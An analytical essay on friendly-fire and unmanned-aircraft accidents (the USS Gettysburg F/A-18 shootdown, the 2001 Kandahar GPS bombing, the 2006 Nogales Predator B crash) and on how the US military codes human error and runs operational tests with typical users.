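By then Gettysburg had already fired both missiles, so the delay did not cause the loss of the jet, but it did leave the third aircraft exposed. The approaching helicopter was also in danger. Its crew had no warning of the first launch, which flared in their night vision goggles, and Gettysburg fired the second missile while they were still nearby.

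TWZ also reports that people on Gettysburg ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire, and that the carrier and the cruiser gave aircrews conflicting information. The remedy for the missed calls depends on which happened, because training would address calls that were ignored and a better radio circuit would address calls that were not heard.

### What the certificate covered

Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* quotes a senior official who said after the report's release that fleet commanders certify ships and squadrons for deployment only if they are manned, trained and equipped for the mission. The official also said the Navy had 18,000 unfilled positions at sea, so certification evidently allows for some unfilled positions.

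According to Eyer, Gettysburg had completed all the training it needed for certification, but at a level that would have counted as failure in the 2000s. He believes the Navy passed the ship because it has too few cruisers and carriers to hold one back. The claim is believable, since the Army's evaluators had a similar reason to be lenient with Patriot batteries, but Eyer gives no scores and relies on people he does not identify.

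The investigation found that the strike group had fewer training opportunities before deployment than expected, and that this harmed cooperation between the cruiser and the air wing. A strike group official told investigators that he would have liked a group exercise longer than two days. If something did not work, the group had no time to try it another way and moved on to the next item on the list.

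The ship had also tested its weapons. *US Navy Shooting Down Own Fighter Points to Larger Problem*, an opinion article from Liberty Nation, quotes a statement that Gettysburg launched a missile and intercepted a target in 2024 with its updated combat software. As with Patriot's test flights, the result was evidence only that the ship could hit a target it aimed at.

The reason nobody noticed the faults is less obvious. If the IFF had been failing eleven times a day during the two-day exercise, the crew would have seen about 22 failures. Either the system became much worse after the ship sailed, or sailors had got used to resetting it and evaluators were not counting resets. Eyer suggests another reason. He says the Navy's engineers delivered the ship's software with known faults and did not tell the crew. According to him, this is normal for minor faults, but these were serious. Evaluators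 who did not know about them would have had no reason to create the conditions in which they mattered.

According to the Business Insider article, the Navy identified "significant degradation" in Gettysburg's main system for working with other units early in the deployment. The degradation affected identification, shared tracking and weapons coordination. The ship stayed in service as the group's air defence commander, and nothing in the public account suggests that anyone re-examined its certificate as a result.

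When Vice Admiral George Wikoff signed off on the investigation, he wrote that, as fleet commander, he had failed to assess the total risk from the group's equipment and its proficiency together. Either problem might have been tolerable alone. A crew with unreliable IFF can manage if it knows the air wing's habits and calls the carrier often, and a crew unfamiliar with the air wing can manage if its equipment reliably distinguishes friendly aircraft from enemy ones.

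Certification also covered forceful backup. The investigators wrote that watchstanders had failed to apply it "as expected, trained on, and certified". It is harder for a sailor to contradict a captain on another ship, late at night and with missiles in the air, than to speak up in a short exercise when the script calls for it. To test forceful backup under realistic conditions, evaluators would have to make the IFF fail without telling the crew, send a tanker home late while the ship is landing a helicopter, and see whether anyone stops the engagement.

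### Repairs, retraining and redactions

Officials said the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shooting on correcting faults in Aegis, nearly as much as the jet's cost of roughly $60 million. The money was for more than one ship. One official told TWZ that the IFF problem on Gettysburg turned out to exist "across the board", and that over 30 surface warships had taken part in the fighting in the region. He said the corrections were still in progress.

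The Navy also began 15 training initiatives, led by the organisation that develops tactics for its surface ships. It set up an Office of Warfighting Advantage to get lessons from accidents into future training, and Hakimzadeh recommended sending the report to dozens of units. More immediately, Shukla writes, the group cut back its flying and tightened its missile defence procedures. Some of the aircrew thought this was not enough and were upset that nobody seemed to be preventing a repeat. An account by the pilot of the destroyed jet ended up on social media.

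As with the Army's reforms after 2003, neither the money nor the number of initiatives shows whether crews are now less likely to fire at a friendly aircraft.

Breaking Defense describes the Gettysburg report as the most heavily redacted of the four that the Navy released about Truman's deployment. The Navy removed the names of those responsible, any punishments and many of the conclusions. An official said he felt no obligation to publish the disciplinary results. Some secrecy about IFF faults makes sense while ships still have them, but that reason does not apply to the punishments. In March 2026, Kuwaiti forces shot down three US F-15Es. The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* relayed early reports that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had fired on them. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reported in September that congressional researchers listed the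 jets as losses to friendly fire, but no official finding on the cause appears to have been published by then.

### The captain's decision

The investigation blamed Hodges more than anyone else. It called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", and wrong given all the information available to him. It also said that he had low situational awareness, that earlier decisions "both in and beyond his control" had constrained him, and that his team could not help him recover.

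Hodges had a minute or two to decide, and some of the information available to him was scattered among a logbook, several consoles and another ship. Eyer says that under the alert in force that night, the ships were meant to shoot anything they had not positively identified as friendly. Many captains would probably fire if they saw two silent tracks coming in low after hearing that all the jets had landed and spending the evening under missile attack.

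The investigators' criticism of Hodges is more convincing about the week before the shooting than about the last minute. They wrote that he had been able to understand and mitigate both the faulty equipment and his crew's weak proficiency. Even without knowing which line of software was wrong, he could have learned that the IFF kept failing, because his own watch officers were writing it down every day, and ordered his crew to check with the carrier by voice before firing at anything near its landing pattern.

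The fleet-wide faults can support either side. If many ships had the same IFF problem but only Gettysburg shot down a Navy jet, other crews must have coped, and something about this ship was different. But that comparison is weak without knowing how often other crews met a silent friendly jet on a low approach, or how many came close to firing. Gettysburg also had its Link 16 trouble, the helicopter and the long separation from the group, and nobody has shown that another ship faced all of these at once.

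Eyer warned in early 2025 that the Navy tends to sacrifice a captain and leave the larger problem alone. The Navy did not quite do that here, because it paid for repairs across the fleet and a vice admiral acknowledged his own failure on the record. A finding against one officer can be correct and still explain only part of an accident. When Captain John Lucas replaced Hodges about a month after the shooting, the ship presumably still had much the same IFF software, since officials still described the repairs as unfinished in December 2025.

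## A GPS receiver, a drone console and the problem of assigning causes

The Aegis and Patriot accidents each involved many people and several computers, so it is hard to say how much one screen or switch contributed. Two smaller accidents resulted largely from a single feature of the equipment. The first, which involved a GPS receiver's default setting, killed American soldiers and their Afghan allies in 2001. The second, which involved a lever on a drone console, destroyed an unarmed drone in Arizona in 2006. Investigators could classify either accident as operator error, and their choice affects the statistics on how often such weapons and aircraft fail because of their interfaces.

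### The battery change

On 5 December 2001, a US special forces team north of Kandahar called for air strikes on Taliban fighters. A B-52 dropped a 2,000-pound satellite-guided bomb that hit the Americans and their allies instead. *Third U.S. Service Member Succumbs to 'Friendly Fire' Wounds* (Rhem, 2001) reported three US dead and 19 injured, and *Defense Department Report, December 5* adds that five Afghan opposition fighters died. Hamid Karzai, soon to lead Afghanistan's interim government, was at the command post that the bomb hit, according to a press report quoted in Backspace's *Friendly Fire Deaths Traced to Dead Battery* (2002).

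An Air Force controller on the ground worked out the target's coordinates with a Precision Lightweight GPS Receiver, a portable device that troops called a "plugger", and then changed its battery. When the receiver came back on, it displayed its own location, as its designers intended, and he radioed those coordinates to the bomber. The Los Angeles Times' *The U.S. Bomb That Nearly Killed Karzai* attributes this explanation to defence officials, who concluded that he had not re-entered the target's coordinates. Time's *The Curse of Friendly Fire* reports that he changed the battery in the middle of the bombing run.

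On this account, no equipment failed. The receiver calculated its position correctly, and the bomb steered to the coordinates it was given. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why 'smart' bombs don't end friendly fire* puts the expected miss distance of such a bomb at 13 metres or less. Officials said on the day that the bomb had landed about 100 metres from the troops. That is rather far for a bomb aimed at the controller, but the officials may have been estimating, or the controller may have stood apart from the others.

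Most people who switch on a navigation device want to know where they are, so showing the user's own position is a sensible default, but it is dangerous on a targeting device because the user's coordinates look much like the target's. If a target is one kilometre due north of the controller, their latitudes differ by about 0.009 degrees and might read 31.959 and 31.950.

StrategyPage's *Air Weapons* (2002) reports that the controller had first given the target to Navy jets in degrees, minutes and seconds, then recalculated it in decimal degrees for the Air Force. A latitude of 31°57′30″, for example, becomes 31.9583. He would therefore have expected unfamiliar digits, which would have made the mistake even easier to make. StrategyPage is a weak source, however, and the change of format may not have mattered.

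An engineer testing the receiver alone would switch it on, check that it showed the right location, and pass it. To find the problem, a tester would have to give working controllers a receiver with a nearly flat battery, let the battery die after they had calculated a target but before they had finished reading it out, and count how many sent their own position instead. Half the controllers could use a receiver that labels the reading "own position" or leaves the target blank until someone enters it again. A bomber crew should take part too, because a crew that knew where the friendly troops were might notice that the target coordinates matched their position.

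StrategyPage reports that the Pentagon concluded troops needed more training with their equipment. A controller who knows about the default is less likely to be misled by it, but every controller has to receive the training and still remember it when the battery runs out. Changing the display would help controllers who had forgotten the training.

### The lever with two jobs

In April 2006 US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) was flying a Predator B drone along the Mexican border at night. The pilot, an employee of the manufacturer, General Atomics, sat at one of two nearly identical consoles in a ground station, and a border agent worked the camera from the other. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter from the US agency that investigates transport accidents, explains that a control called the condition lever had a different function on each console.

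| Lever position | On the console flying the aircraft | On the camera console |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the fuel valve | Opens the camera's iris |
| Middle | Closes the fuel valve, stopping the engine | Locks the iris |
| Back | Turns the propeller blades edge-on to the wind | Narrows the iris |

Camera operators usually left the lever on their console in the middle. If the pilot's console failed, the pilot could take over the aircraft from the camera console, but had to move its lever forward first. The checklist included this step, but the equipment did not enforce it.

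accidents.app's *Aviation Accident Summary CHI06MA121*, a copy of the NTSB's brief, gives the sequence. The pilot came back on duty at 03:00, and soon afterwards his console froze. He asked the border agent to move and switched control to the second console without using the checklist. He later said he had been in a hurry. The lever was in the middle, so the fuel valve closed and the engine stopped.

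The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. He was at the second console, where the display in front of him did not normally show engine data as it did at the pilot's console. A lower screen showed the data, but among several other highlighted warnings that were not ranked by priority, and the console used the same tone for every kind of fault. He thought that the second console might have frozen as well. He and a technician decided to cut the radio link, which should have made the aircraft climb to 15,000 feet and circle by itself until they could reconnect.

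Without engine power, the drone could only glide. It had already shut down its satellite link to save its battery, and its automatic ignition did not work without that link. It descended behind the mountains, out of radio range, and crashed within 100 yards of a house, injuring nobody. The NTSB concluded that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had diagnosed the problem quickly.

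Not everything worked as specified at Nogales. The first console froze, and nobody ever found out why. It had frozen or failed to respond nine times in three months, including twice that day before take-off. The backup existed for this situation, but the lever, the valve and the transfer of control turned the frozen screen into a crash, even though they all worked as their designers had intended.

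Testers could have run a simple test with a real user while the aircraft was parked. They would have left the second console set up for the camera, frozen the first without warning, asked a newly trained pilot to take over, and checked whether the engine kept running. The accident pilot had flown this model for only 27 hours. His training records show that he had not done the lessons on handing over control, and there was no simulator to practise on. His earlier experience was mostly on the Predator A, whose console had no condition lever.

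The fault had already appeared in July 2004, during a Coast Guard operational test of the Altair, a very similar General Atomics aircraft. A crew switched consoles and the engine stopped in the same way, but they were high enough to restart it. *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data* (Williams, 2004), a study for the Federal Aviation Administration, described the incident 16 months before the Nogales crash. It also described a Predator that crashed after a crew did the handover steps in the wrong order and turned off both the engine and the system that kept the aircraft stable. In the month of the Nogales crash, *Human Factors Implications of Unmanned Aircraft Accidents* (Williams, 2006) listed handovers as one of three recurring control problems in unmanned aircraft.

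So more testing would not have been enough unless somebody also changed the console afterwards, or at least made sure that the next operator's pilots had practised the handover. After the crash, engineers proposed a change that would block a transfer while the levers were in different positions. In October 2007 the NTSB still could not judge whether it worked, because CBP and General Atomics had not released the details.

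### One crash, several causes

FlightGlobal, an aviation news service, reported that operator error had caused the crash, based on the NTSB's preliminary information. The NTSB's final statement of probable cause also put operator error first, citing the pilot's failure to use the checklist. It then named the absence of an instructor, whom CBP had required to be in the room whenever this pilot flew. It listed the repeated lockups, the manufacturer's poor maintenance procedures and CBP's weak supervision of the programme as contributing factors.

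Neither list includes the lever. In its letter to CBP, however, the NTSB says that giving one lever two functions can create an unsafe condition if the pilot does not follow procedure. The first of the letter's 17 recommendations is to modify the aircraft system so that the engine cannot stop by accident, and the second is to improve the warnings. A researcher would therefore record the cause of the crash as a procedural error if they relied on the NTSB's official finding, but as bad design if they relied on its recommendations.

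In *Human Factors Analysis of Predator B Crash*, Carrigan, Long and colleagues traced the direct cause to a failure of the displays followed by a failed transfer of control. They also identified organisational causes that they said the NTSB's report had not addressed. That criticism is a little harsh, because the NTSB discussed spare parts, maintenance and oversight at length.

### What the mishap studies count

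Published estimates of how often people cause drone accidents vary widely. Aviation Today's *Learning from UAV Mishaps* (2005) reports that a 2003 Pentagon reliability study found human error in 17% of mishaps, while other studies put the figure between 34% and 51%. In a 2006 journal article, a US Air Force team led by the physician Anthony Tvaryanas reviewed 221 mishaps from all four services between 1994 and 2003 and found human factors in 133 of them (60.2%).

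Part of the difference probably comes from how "human" causes are defined. Tvaryanas and his colleagues used the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which sorts causes into four levels: unsafe acts by the operator; conditions that make such acts more likely, such as fatigue; unsafe supervision; and organisational influences, such as a lack of money or poor equipment design. An accident with a cause at any of these levels can count as "human", even if the person at the controls did nothing wrong. The 60.2% therefore measures neither operator error nor bad interfaces.

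Williams tried to examine the interface more closely. He collected military accident records and sorted them first by whether the cause was human factors, maintenance or aircraft parts, and then, for the human-factors cases, by the specific problem. One accident could go into several categories. Some of the records were a single sentence long, and he relied partly on his own judgement.

| Aircraft | Accidents | Human factors | Display or alarm problem | Take-off or landing error by a pilot standing outside |
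|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter (Army) | 32 | 15 (47%) | up to 3 (9%) | 10 (31%) |
| Shadow (Army) | 24 | 5 (21%) | up to 4 (17%) | none |
| Pioneer (Navy) | 239 | 68 (28%) | not separated | 53 (22%) |
| Predator (Air Force) | 12 | 8 (67%) | up to 3 (25%) | none |

The counts of display and alarm problems are upper limits because Williams may have counted one accident in both groups. For most of the aircraft, broken parts contributed to accidents at least as often as human factors did, which is a reason to doubt that interfaces explain most failures.

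The coding matters most in the last column. A pilot standing by the runway steered the Hunter and the Pioneer during landings with a hand-held controller. When the aircraft flies towards the pilot, left and right are reversed. If the pilot steers the wrong way, the accident could be coded as a landing error or as a fault in the control's design. Williams gave these accidents their own category. If they count as interface failures, the Hunter's share rises from at most 9% to as much as 41%. The 41% is an upper limit because Williams blamed the reversal for only part of the difficulty. The Shadow avoided the problem by landing automatically, but its landing system played a part in six of its 24 accidents.

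Manning, Rash and colleagues (2004) used many of the same Army records in *The Role of Human Causal Factors in U.S. Army Unmanned Aerial Vehicle* but reached a very different result on design. They coded 56 accidents under both HFACS and the Army's own scheme and found human error in 18, or 32%. Both schemes had a category that covered badly designed equipment. They put no accidents in the HFACS category and only one in the Army's, because a contractor had not done the right maintenance. One pilot steered the wrong way because the aircraft was flying towards him, and they recorded this as his "perceptual error".

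Their 32% is a share of all 56 accidents, including 17 for which the Army had not determined a cause. Without those 17, the share is 18 in 39, or 46%. Manning and colleagues acknowledge that assigning the categories was partly subjective and that other researchers might have chosen differently.

Defensible figures for the share of Predator accidents involving the interface range from 25% to 89%, depending on whether the interface has to be a separate category, a plausible cause or merely a topic in the investigation. Williams's categories for displays and alarms cover at most a quarter of the accidents. In one other accident, a pilot accidentally started a program that erased the aircraft's memory in flight. Williams classed this as a procedural error, although he thought it remarkable that the software allowed it. Counting that accident and the botched handover as interface problems would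 raise the limit to 5 in 12, or 42%. Williams also cites a 2004 report by Tvaryanas, in which the interface was discussed in 89% of Predator accident records and named as a cause in 44% of those.

Some accidents fit more than one category. A Global Hawk, a large and highly automated reconnaissance drone, ran off a runway after its planning software set a taxi speed of 155 knots. Williams classified this as a human factors accident because the planning process was complicated. The rule used for the Vincennes and Patriot accidents classifies a failure by where the correct information was. Under that rule, the wrong speed was a software fault, and the interface also failed because the crew did not know about the command.

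Researchers have kept using HFACS. *Recurrent error pathways in HFACS data* (Tvaryanas and Thompson, 2008) applied it to 95 Predator mishaps and safety incidents to look for recurring patterns, and Oncu's *An Analysis of Human Causal Factors in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV) Accidents* applied it to American and Turkish accidents. Looking for patterns makes better use of the scheme than adding up single causes, but no scheme can recover what the original investigator did not ask about. If a report records that the pilot skipped the checklist but does not mention the lever, everyone who codes it later will attribute the accident to the pilot's carelessness.

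### Hindsight

Investigators already know the outcome, which can lead to hindsight bias, the tendency to believe that those involved should have seen it coming. Hawley complained of this bias in the case of the officer whom an Army board wanted to reprimand for the second Patriot shootdown. Anyone reading the Nogales report knows which lever to watch, but the pilot was dealing with two consoles that might have frozen, a falling aircraft and no clear warning about the engine.

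The bias also makes ordinary behaviour look exceptional. A researcher quoted by The Christian Science Monitor had looked for culprits in an earlier friendly-fire accident, but found small, ordinary failures to share information and coordinate. An investigator who examines only accidents will find shortcuts in most of them and may conclude that shortcuts caused them all. To know whether the Nogales pilot was unusually careless, the NTSB would have needed to know how other pilots handled frozen consoles, including when no accident followed. The NTSB wrote in its letter that CBP and General Atomics had come to accept the lockups as routine, but did not say how often pilots used the checklist.

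One remedy is to put other qualified pilots in the same situation without telling them how it ended. The finding against the first pilot explains a good deal if nearly all of them remember the lever, but very little if most of them also forget it.

Hindsight does not explain everything at Nogales, though. The instructor came in from a building across the ramp, heard from the pilot what had happened, looked at the controls and said they were in the wrong position. The pilot's account must have helped him, but the pilot knew the same facts and had not seen the problem. An experienced person could see it, which is presumably why CBP had wanted one in the room.

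### The moral crumple zone

The researcher Madeleine Elish makes a more political criticism. She argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for a crash and so protect the technology and the organisation behind it. The operator is nominally in control but may have had little real power over what the system did. Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

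Her argument explains why an organisation might prefer a finding of operator error. Retraining one crew costs less than changing every console, and it avoids the question of who approved the console. The argument also applies to weapons with a human in the loop. A person who has ten seconds to approve a shot and no independent information can do little to protect the target, but can still be held responsible afterwards.

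The argument fits the crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 fairly well, although the British inquiry largely declined to blame them. It fits the captain of the Gettysburg less well, since he had a week to deal with his ship's faulty equipment. The Nogales pilot is somewhere in between. He had real control of the aircraft and a checklist at the console, but the design allowed a single omission to stop the engine and then gave him little help in finding out. The NTSB named his mistake in its finding but sent its recommendations to CBP, so he did not take all of the blame.

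In June 2003 a B-52 over Djibouti bombed US Marines, killing one. The Washington Times (2004) obtained a confidential Air Force report that placed responsibility "squarely and solely" on the crew members who aimed the bomb. They had let the cross hairs move onto a friendly position and had not checked them before release. The Air Force then opened a second investigation. Elish's argument is a reason to ask what the crew's screens showed and why such a technique was possible, but we can't infer the answers from it.

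### Duties that remain

Operators do have duties that a better design would not remove. A bomber crew has to check what it is aiming at, however good the sight is. In April 2002 an American F-16 pilot dropped a laser-guided bomb on Canadian soldiers who were training at Tarnak Farms in Afghanistan, killing four. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Disciplinary authority for friendly fire incident changed*, a joint investigation found that the flight's two pilots had failed to exercise appropriate flight discipline. A finding like that may be right even if a clearer display of friendly positions would have prevented the attack. Almost any equipment could be better, so if a possible improvement were enough to excuse the operator, operators would almost never be responsible for their mistakes.

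However, a pilot can be at fault for skipping a step that is also a poor way to keep an engine running. Suppose careful pilots forget the lever in one handover out of 50. Each may deserve criticism, but an organisation that makes 500 handovers should expect about ten stopped engines. Punishing those ten pilots will probably not reduce the number much, whereas a lock that blocks the transfer until the lever is set correctly would prevent nearly all the stoppages. Investigators need to report both the pilot's fault and the poor safeguard, and people who compile statistics need categories for both.

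Commanders and managers also have duties, and several of those at issue in the Nogales crash had nothing to do with the pilot's skill. CBP accepted a ground station that kept freezing. There were hardly any spare parts on site, so the technician got the aircraft airborne that evening by swapping the processor cards between the two consoles. The NTSB warned that this might move a fault to the backup. A trainee official had approved the pilot verbally, on condition that an instructor was present, and nobody stopped the flight when the instructor was absent. Ten days after the crash, the Air Force officer who reviewed the pilot's training records refused to approve him because he had not completed the training.

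## How the US military tests a weapon with typical users

The fault that stopped the drone's engine at Nogales had appeared 21 months earlier, when a Coast Guard crew switched consoles during an operational test. Section 139 of Title 10 of the US Code defines operational testing as testing a weapon in the field "under realistic combat conditions" and evaluating the results. Testers have to determine whether the weapon is effective and suitable "for use in combat by typical military users".

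Congress has therefore decided that the operator must be tested as part of the system. The definition leaves open what makes a user typical, how many users a test needs, and how many mistakes they may make. Testers must decide these for each weapon, and their choices can make the same weapon look safe or dangerous.

### From mock-up to full production

The law grew out of distrust. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, recount that Congress began requiring reports on operational tests in 1971. The Pentagon then told each service to assign testing to a command independent of both the developers and the eventual users. In 1983 Congress created DOT&E to oversee those commands. The President appoints its civilian director with the Senate's consent.

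A new weapon usually goes through several kinds of test before a service buys it in quantity.

| Stage | Who runs it | Who operates the weapon | What a bad result can hold up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-factors checks | Manufacturer and programme office | Engineers, sometimes borrowed soldiers | The design of a screen or control |
| Developmental test | Programme office and manufacturer | Often the manufacturer's staff | Entry into tests with soldiers |
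| Limited user test | The service | Soldiers | The decision to start production |
| Initial operational test | The service's test command | Soldiers | Full-rate production |
| Follow-on test | The service's test command | Soldiers | Release of an upgrade |

In human-factors checks, engineers test whether people can read the symbols, reach the controls and finish their tasks in time. These checks cost little and come early enough to change the design, but the Army ran them on Patriot for two decades without discovering that crews could not supervise the system. Developmental tests also cover compliance with the contract, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023).

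The main legal barrier comes later. A major weapon programme may not go beyond low-rate production, a first limited run, until it has completed initial operational testing. OpenJurist's *10 USC 2399* reproduces this provision under its former number, and it is now section 4171. PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §4171* explains that contractor employees who worked on a system may not run its operational tests, and that simulations and document reviews alone do not count as operational testing.

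A programme has to complete the test but does not have to pass it. DOT&E reports what the testers found, and other officials decide whether to buy the weapon. They may delay the purchase after a bad report, but they are not required to.

### The Integrated Battle Command System

One Army programme that did wait was the Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS), which connects Patriot's radars and launchers with other sensors so that crews in different command posts can share one picture of the sky. This addresses a weakness of the battery that shot down the Tornado in 2003, which had only its own radar and a borrowed radio link.

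The Army held two developmental tests with live missiles at White Sands in May and November 2015. DOT&E reported that staff of the manufacturer, Northrop Grumman, used the system to defeat missile threats. Soldiers then operated it in a limited user test from March to May 2016. That test included three 72-hour periods of continuous operation, two missile flights and simulated battles on real hardware.

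The soldiers' workstations lagged and froze during missions, and the median repair took about 13 minutes. For most of the continuous operation, the screens showed several false tracks when only one target aircraft was flying, and operators often struggled to pick out the important tracks. They could not coordinate effectively with the headquarters that authorise identifications and engagements. In surveys, 40% of the operators complained of poor training.

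The Army required a 90% chance that the system would run for 72 hours without a failure that forced it to stop. The test showed a 6% chance. If such failures come at a constant rate, the system would average about 26 hours between them, and it would need to average about 680 to meet the requirement.

This was not very surprising, because by February the system had been running for only six to eight hours between such failures, and the Army itself required 31 hours before the user test could start. DOT&E warned that the system was not ready, but the Army went ahead. A bad developmental result can delay a user test only if someone enforces the entry standard.

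In August 2016 the Army put the decision to start production, planned for November, on hold until Northrop Grumman fixed the software. The Army officially cited the software rather than the operators' complaints, but the soldiers' experience showed how much the faults mattered in an air battle. DOT&E also told the Army to correct the training and complete the manuals. The comparison with 2015 is imperfect because the soldiers had longer and more varied tasks than the contractors. Still, the 2015 flights alone would have given a much better impression of the system.

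Because the software was unstable and the soldiers were undertrained, the testers could assess operators only on basic missions. The test therefore showed little about how a competent crew would handle an uncertain identification on a working system.

A second user test in 2020 went better. DOT&E found the software more stable and the hardware more reliable, although different command posts sometimes saw inconsistent air pictures. Pandemic travel restrictions kept DOT&E staff from watching the test. The Army made the production decision that November, four years later than originally planned.

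The initial operational test ran from August 2021 to October 2022. According to DOT&E's *Army Integrated Air and Missile Defense (AIAMD)*, the test combined simulated battles, live aircraft and three missile flights, and supported the April 2023 approval of full-rate production. DOT&E's findings on how well soldiers could use the system are in a classified report.

In that evaluation, DOT&E covered human-system interaction and training under "suitability", along with failure rates and repair times. Hawley had complained of a similar division in the Army's Patriot tests, where soldier performance counted as a support issue. DOT&E's division is less worrying because its "effectiveness" assessment covered whether soldiers had the information they needed to identify and engage threats. But a tester still has to count a crew's attack on a friendly aircraft against the weapon's effectiveness, rather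 than record it only as a training problem.

### Choosing and training the crews

When a new weapon's future depends on a good test result, the service has a reason to test it with its best people. DOT&E's *Realistic Operational Conditions Guidance 3.0* therefore lists typical operators and maintainers among the conditions of a realistic test, along with equipment similar to the production model and an adequate imitation of the enemy. The test plan must describe the personnel in advance, which makes a hand-picked crew easier to spot.

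For an air defence battery, typical operators would include a recently arrived lieutenant and an assistant who until now has worked with someone else. The test crews should come from more than one unit, because if they all learned from the same instructor, testers can mistake that instructor's habits for a property of the weapon.

A new weapon has no typical users yet, so the test crews need training first, and they can get too little or too much. The IBCS soldiers got too little. A crew that the manufacturer's engineers have coached for months has had too much, and will know workarounds that no ordinary unit would learn. The fairest standard is the course that ordinary units will get, with the same instructors. Evaluators should test the crews after the course and before the operational test, so that if a crew later fails at a procedure, they can tell whether it never learned the procedure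 or knew it but could not carry it out in time.

If the Army has not finished developing the training course when the test is due, it can postpone the test or run it and accept that the result may change once proper training exists. It should not have contractors coach the crews instead and then describe those crews as typical users.

### Making the equipment fail

The Tornado and Gettysburg accidents both involved trouble with IFF and data links, so a realistic test needs to include such failures without warning the crews. Testers can combine them systematically using design of experiments. Suppose they vary whether the data link works, whether IFF works, and whether an incoming track is a missile or a friendly jet, which gives eight combinations. If five crews each face all eight in random order, the testers get 40 runs, 20 of them with a friendly jet. They can use those 20 to compare ten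 runs with the link working and ten without it, and then regroup them to compare runs with and without working IFF. A tester who varied one thing at a time would need more runs to learn as much, and might never discover that losing the link is harmless unless IFF fails too. However, only five runs would combine both failures with a friendly jet, which is very few.

Safety limits what testers can do with real equipment, since no one should fly a crewed jet with its transponder off towards a live missile battery. The crew can track a real aircraft while the launchers are disconnected, and can fire real missiles at drones, but testers have to simulate most of the confusing cases. The law does not let simulation replace the field test, and a poor simulator can make the results misleading. If it never produces ghost tracks, for instance, the test cannot show whether a crew can deal with them.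 In 2020 DOT&E warned that faults in the tools simulating Patriot's radars and launchers made it harder to assess how effective IBCS was.

### Measuring workload, trust and results

Testers often measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which operators rate factors such as mental demand, time pressure and frustration. They can measure usability with the System Usability Scale, which converts operators' agreement or disagreement with ten statements into a score from 0 to 100. Operators can complete both quickly, soon after a run.

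Testers can better assess situational awareness by measuring it directly. In a simulator, the tester can freeze the battle without warning, blank the screens and ask which tracks are friendly, which are climbing and where each will be in a minute. The tester then checks the answers against the computer's record. If an officer on Vincennes who believed that the airliner was diving had been tested this way, the tester would have seen at once that the officer's confident answer was wrong. The pause disturbs the battle, so testers should use it in only some runs.

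It is easy to ask operators how much they trust a machine, but a high score is not necessarily good. Operators should trust the machine when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong, which specialists call calibrated trust. Suppose one crew accepts 95% of correct recommendations and 90% of incorrect ones, while another accepts 90% of correct recommendations and 20% of incorrect ones. Even if both crews report the same level of trust on a questionnaire, the second crew's trust is much better calibrated, because the first crew hardly distinguishes between correct and incorrect recommendations.

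Questionnaires cannot replace these results, because people can't report a mistake they have not noticed. The watchstanders on Gettysburg did not know that their IFF was failing, so if asked before the shooting how well they understood the air picture, they might have rated themselves highly. Operators may also prefer a display that makes the weapon more dangerous. For example, removing the warning that a track has not answered IFF makes the screen cleaner and the work easier, so workload and usability scores may improve while the crew attacks more friendly aircraft.

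Questionnaires help explain results. The Army learned from them that 40% of its operators found the IBCS training poor, which it could not have learned by counting wrongful engagements. Testers can also record what crews do before they fire, such as how often they call headquarters about a silent track and how many seconds they have left when they decide. Wrongful shots are rare, so these measures provide more data, but they are useful only if crews that check more often also make fewer mistakes.

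### How many engagements are enough

If crews face 30 friendly tracks under difficult conditions and never fire at one, the test rules out only wrongful engagement rates above roughly 10%, at 95% confidence. At a true rate of 10%, crews would complete all 30 without a wrongful engagement about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). A weapon that attacks one friendly aircraft in 20 under these conditions would produce the same result about one time in five.

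If a test has no wrongful shots in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on the wrongful-shot rate is about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 1% at that confidence level takes about 300 trials without a wrongful shot.

Those 300 trials also have to be independent, and trials with the same crew are not. A crew that has misunderstood what a symbol means will misunderstand it every time. Statisticians describe this with the intra-crew correlation, which is 0 if knowing how a crew did in one trial is no help in predicting its other trials, and 1 if each crew always gets the same result. If each crew does *m* trials and the correlation is ρ, the number of trials is worth only

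total trials / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With ten crews, 30 trials each and a correlation of 0.1, that is 300 / 3.9, or about 77. The upper bound rises from 1% to about 4%.

| Crews | Trials per crew | Total trials | Equivalent independent trials | Highest rate compatible with no wrongful shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 300 | 77 | about 4% |
| 10 | 300 | 3,000 | 97 | about 3% |
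| 60 | 5 | 300 | 214 | about 1.4% |
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 300 | about 1% |

Keeping the same ten crews in the simulator for ten times as long gains almost nothing. At this correlation, their trials never count as more than 100 independent trials, however many they do. Testers who want a stronger result need more crews, but crews are busy, and a service may have few who are trained on a new system.

The formula is only an approximation when the event is rare, and testers cannot estimate the correlation from a test in which nobody made the mistake. They have to estimate it from a measure that varies more, such as how often each crew missed a check, or repeat the calculation with several plausible values. At a correlation of 0.3, the same ten crews with 30 trials each would count as about 31 independent trials, and the bound would be back near 10%.

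Even a good bound applies only to the mix of situations in the test. If all 300 friendly tracks answered IFF queries, a perfect score shows only how crews treat friendly aircraft that identify themselves.

Few programmes could do this for every kind of failure, but a smaller test is still useful because it can expose a bad design quickly. For example, if three out of five crews fire at the same friendly jet, testers can tell that something is wrong without running 300 trials.

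### Guidance on AI and autonomy

The Pentagon has recently written separate guidance for weapons with more capable software. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, and is based partly on Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomous weapons. Guidebooks for developmental testers followed in 2025. One of them, *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), recommends testing calibrated trust and human-machine teaming during development, while problems are still cheap to fix. Later testing can leave little time for fixes before production. The Army, for example, had planned to start producing IBCS only a few months after soldiers first tried it in a formal user test.

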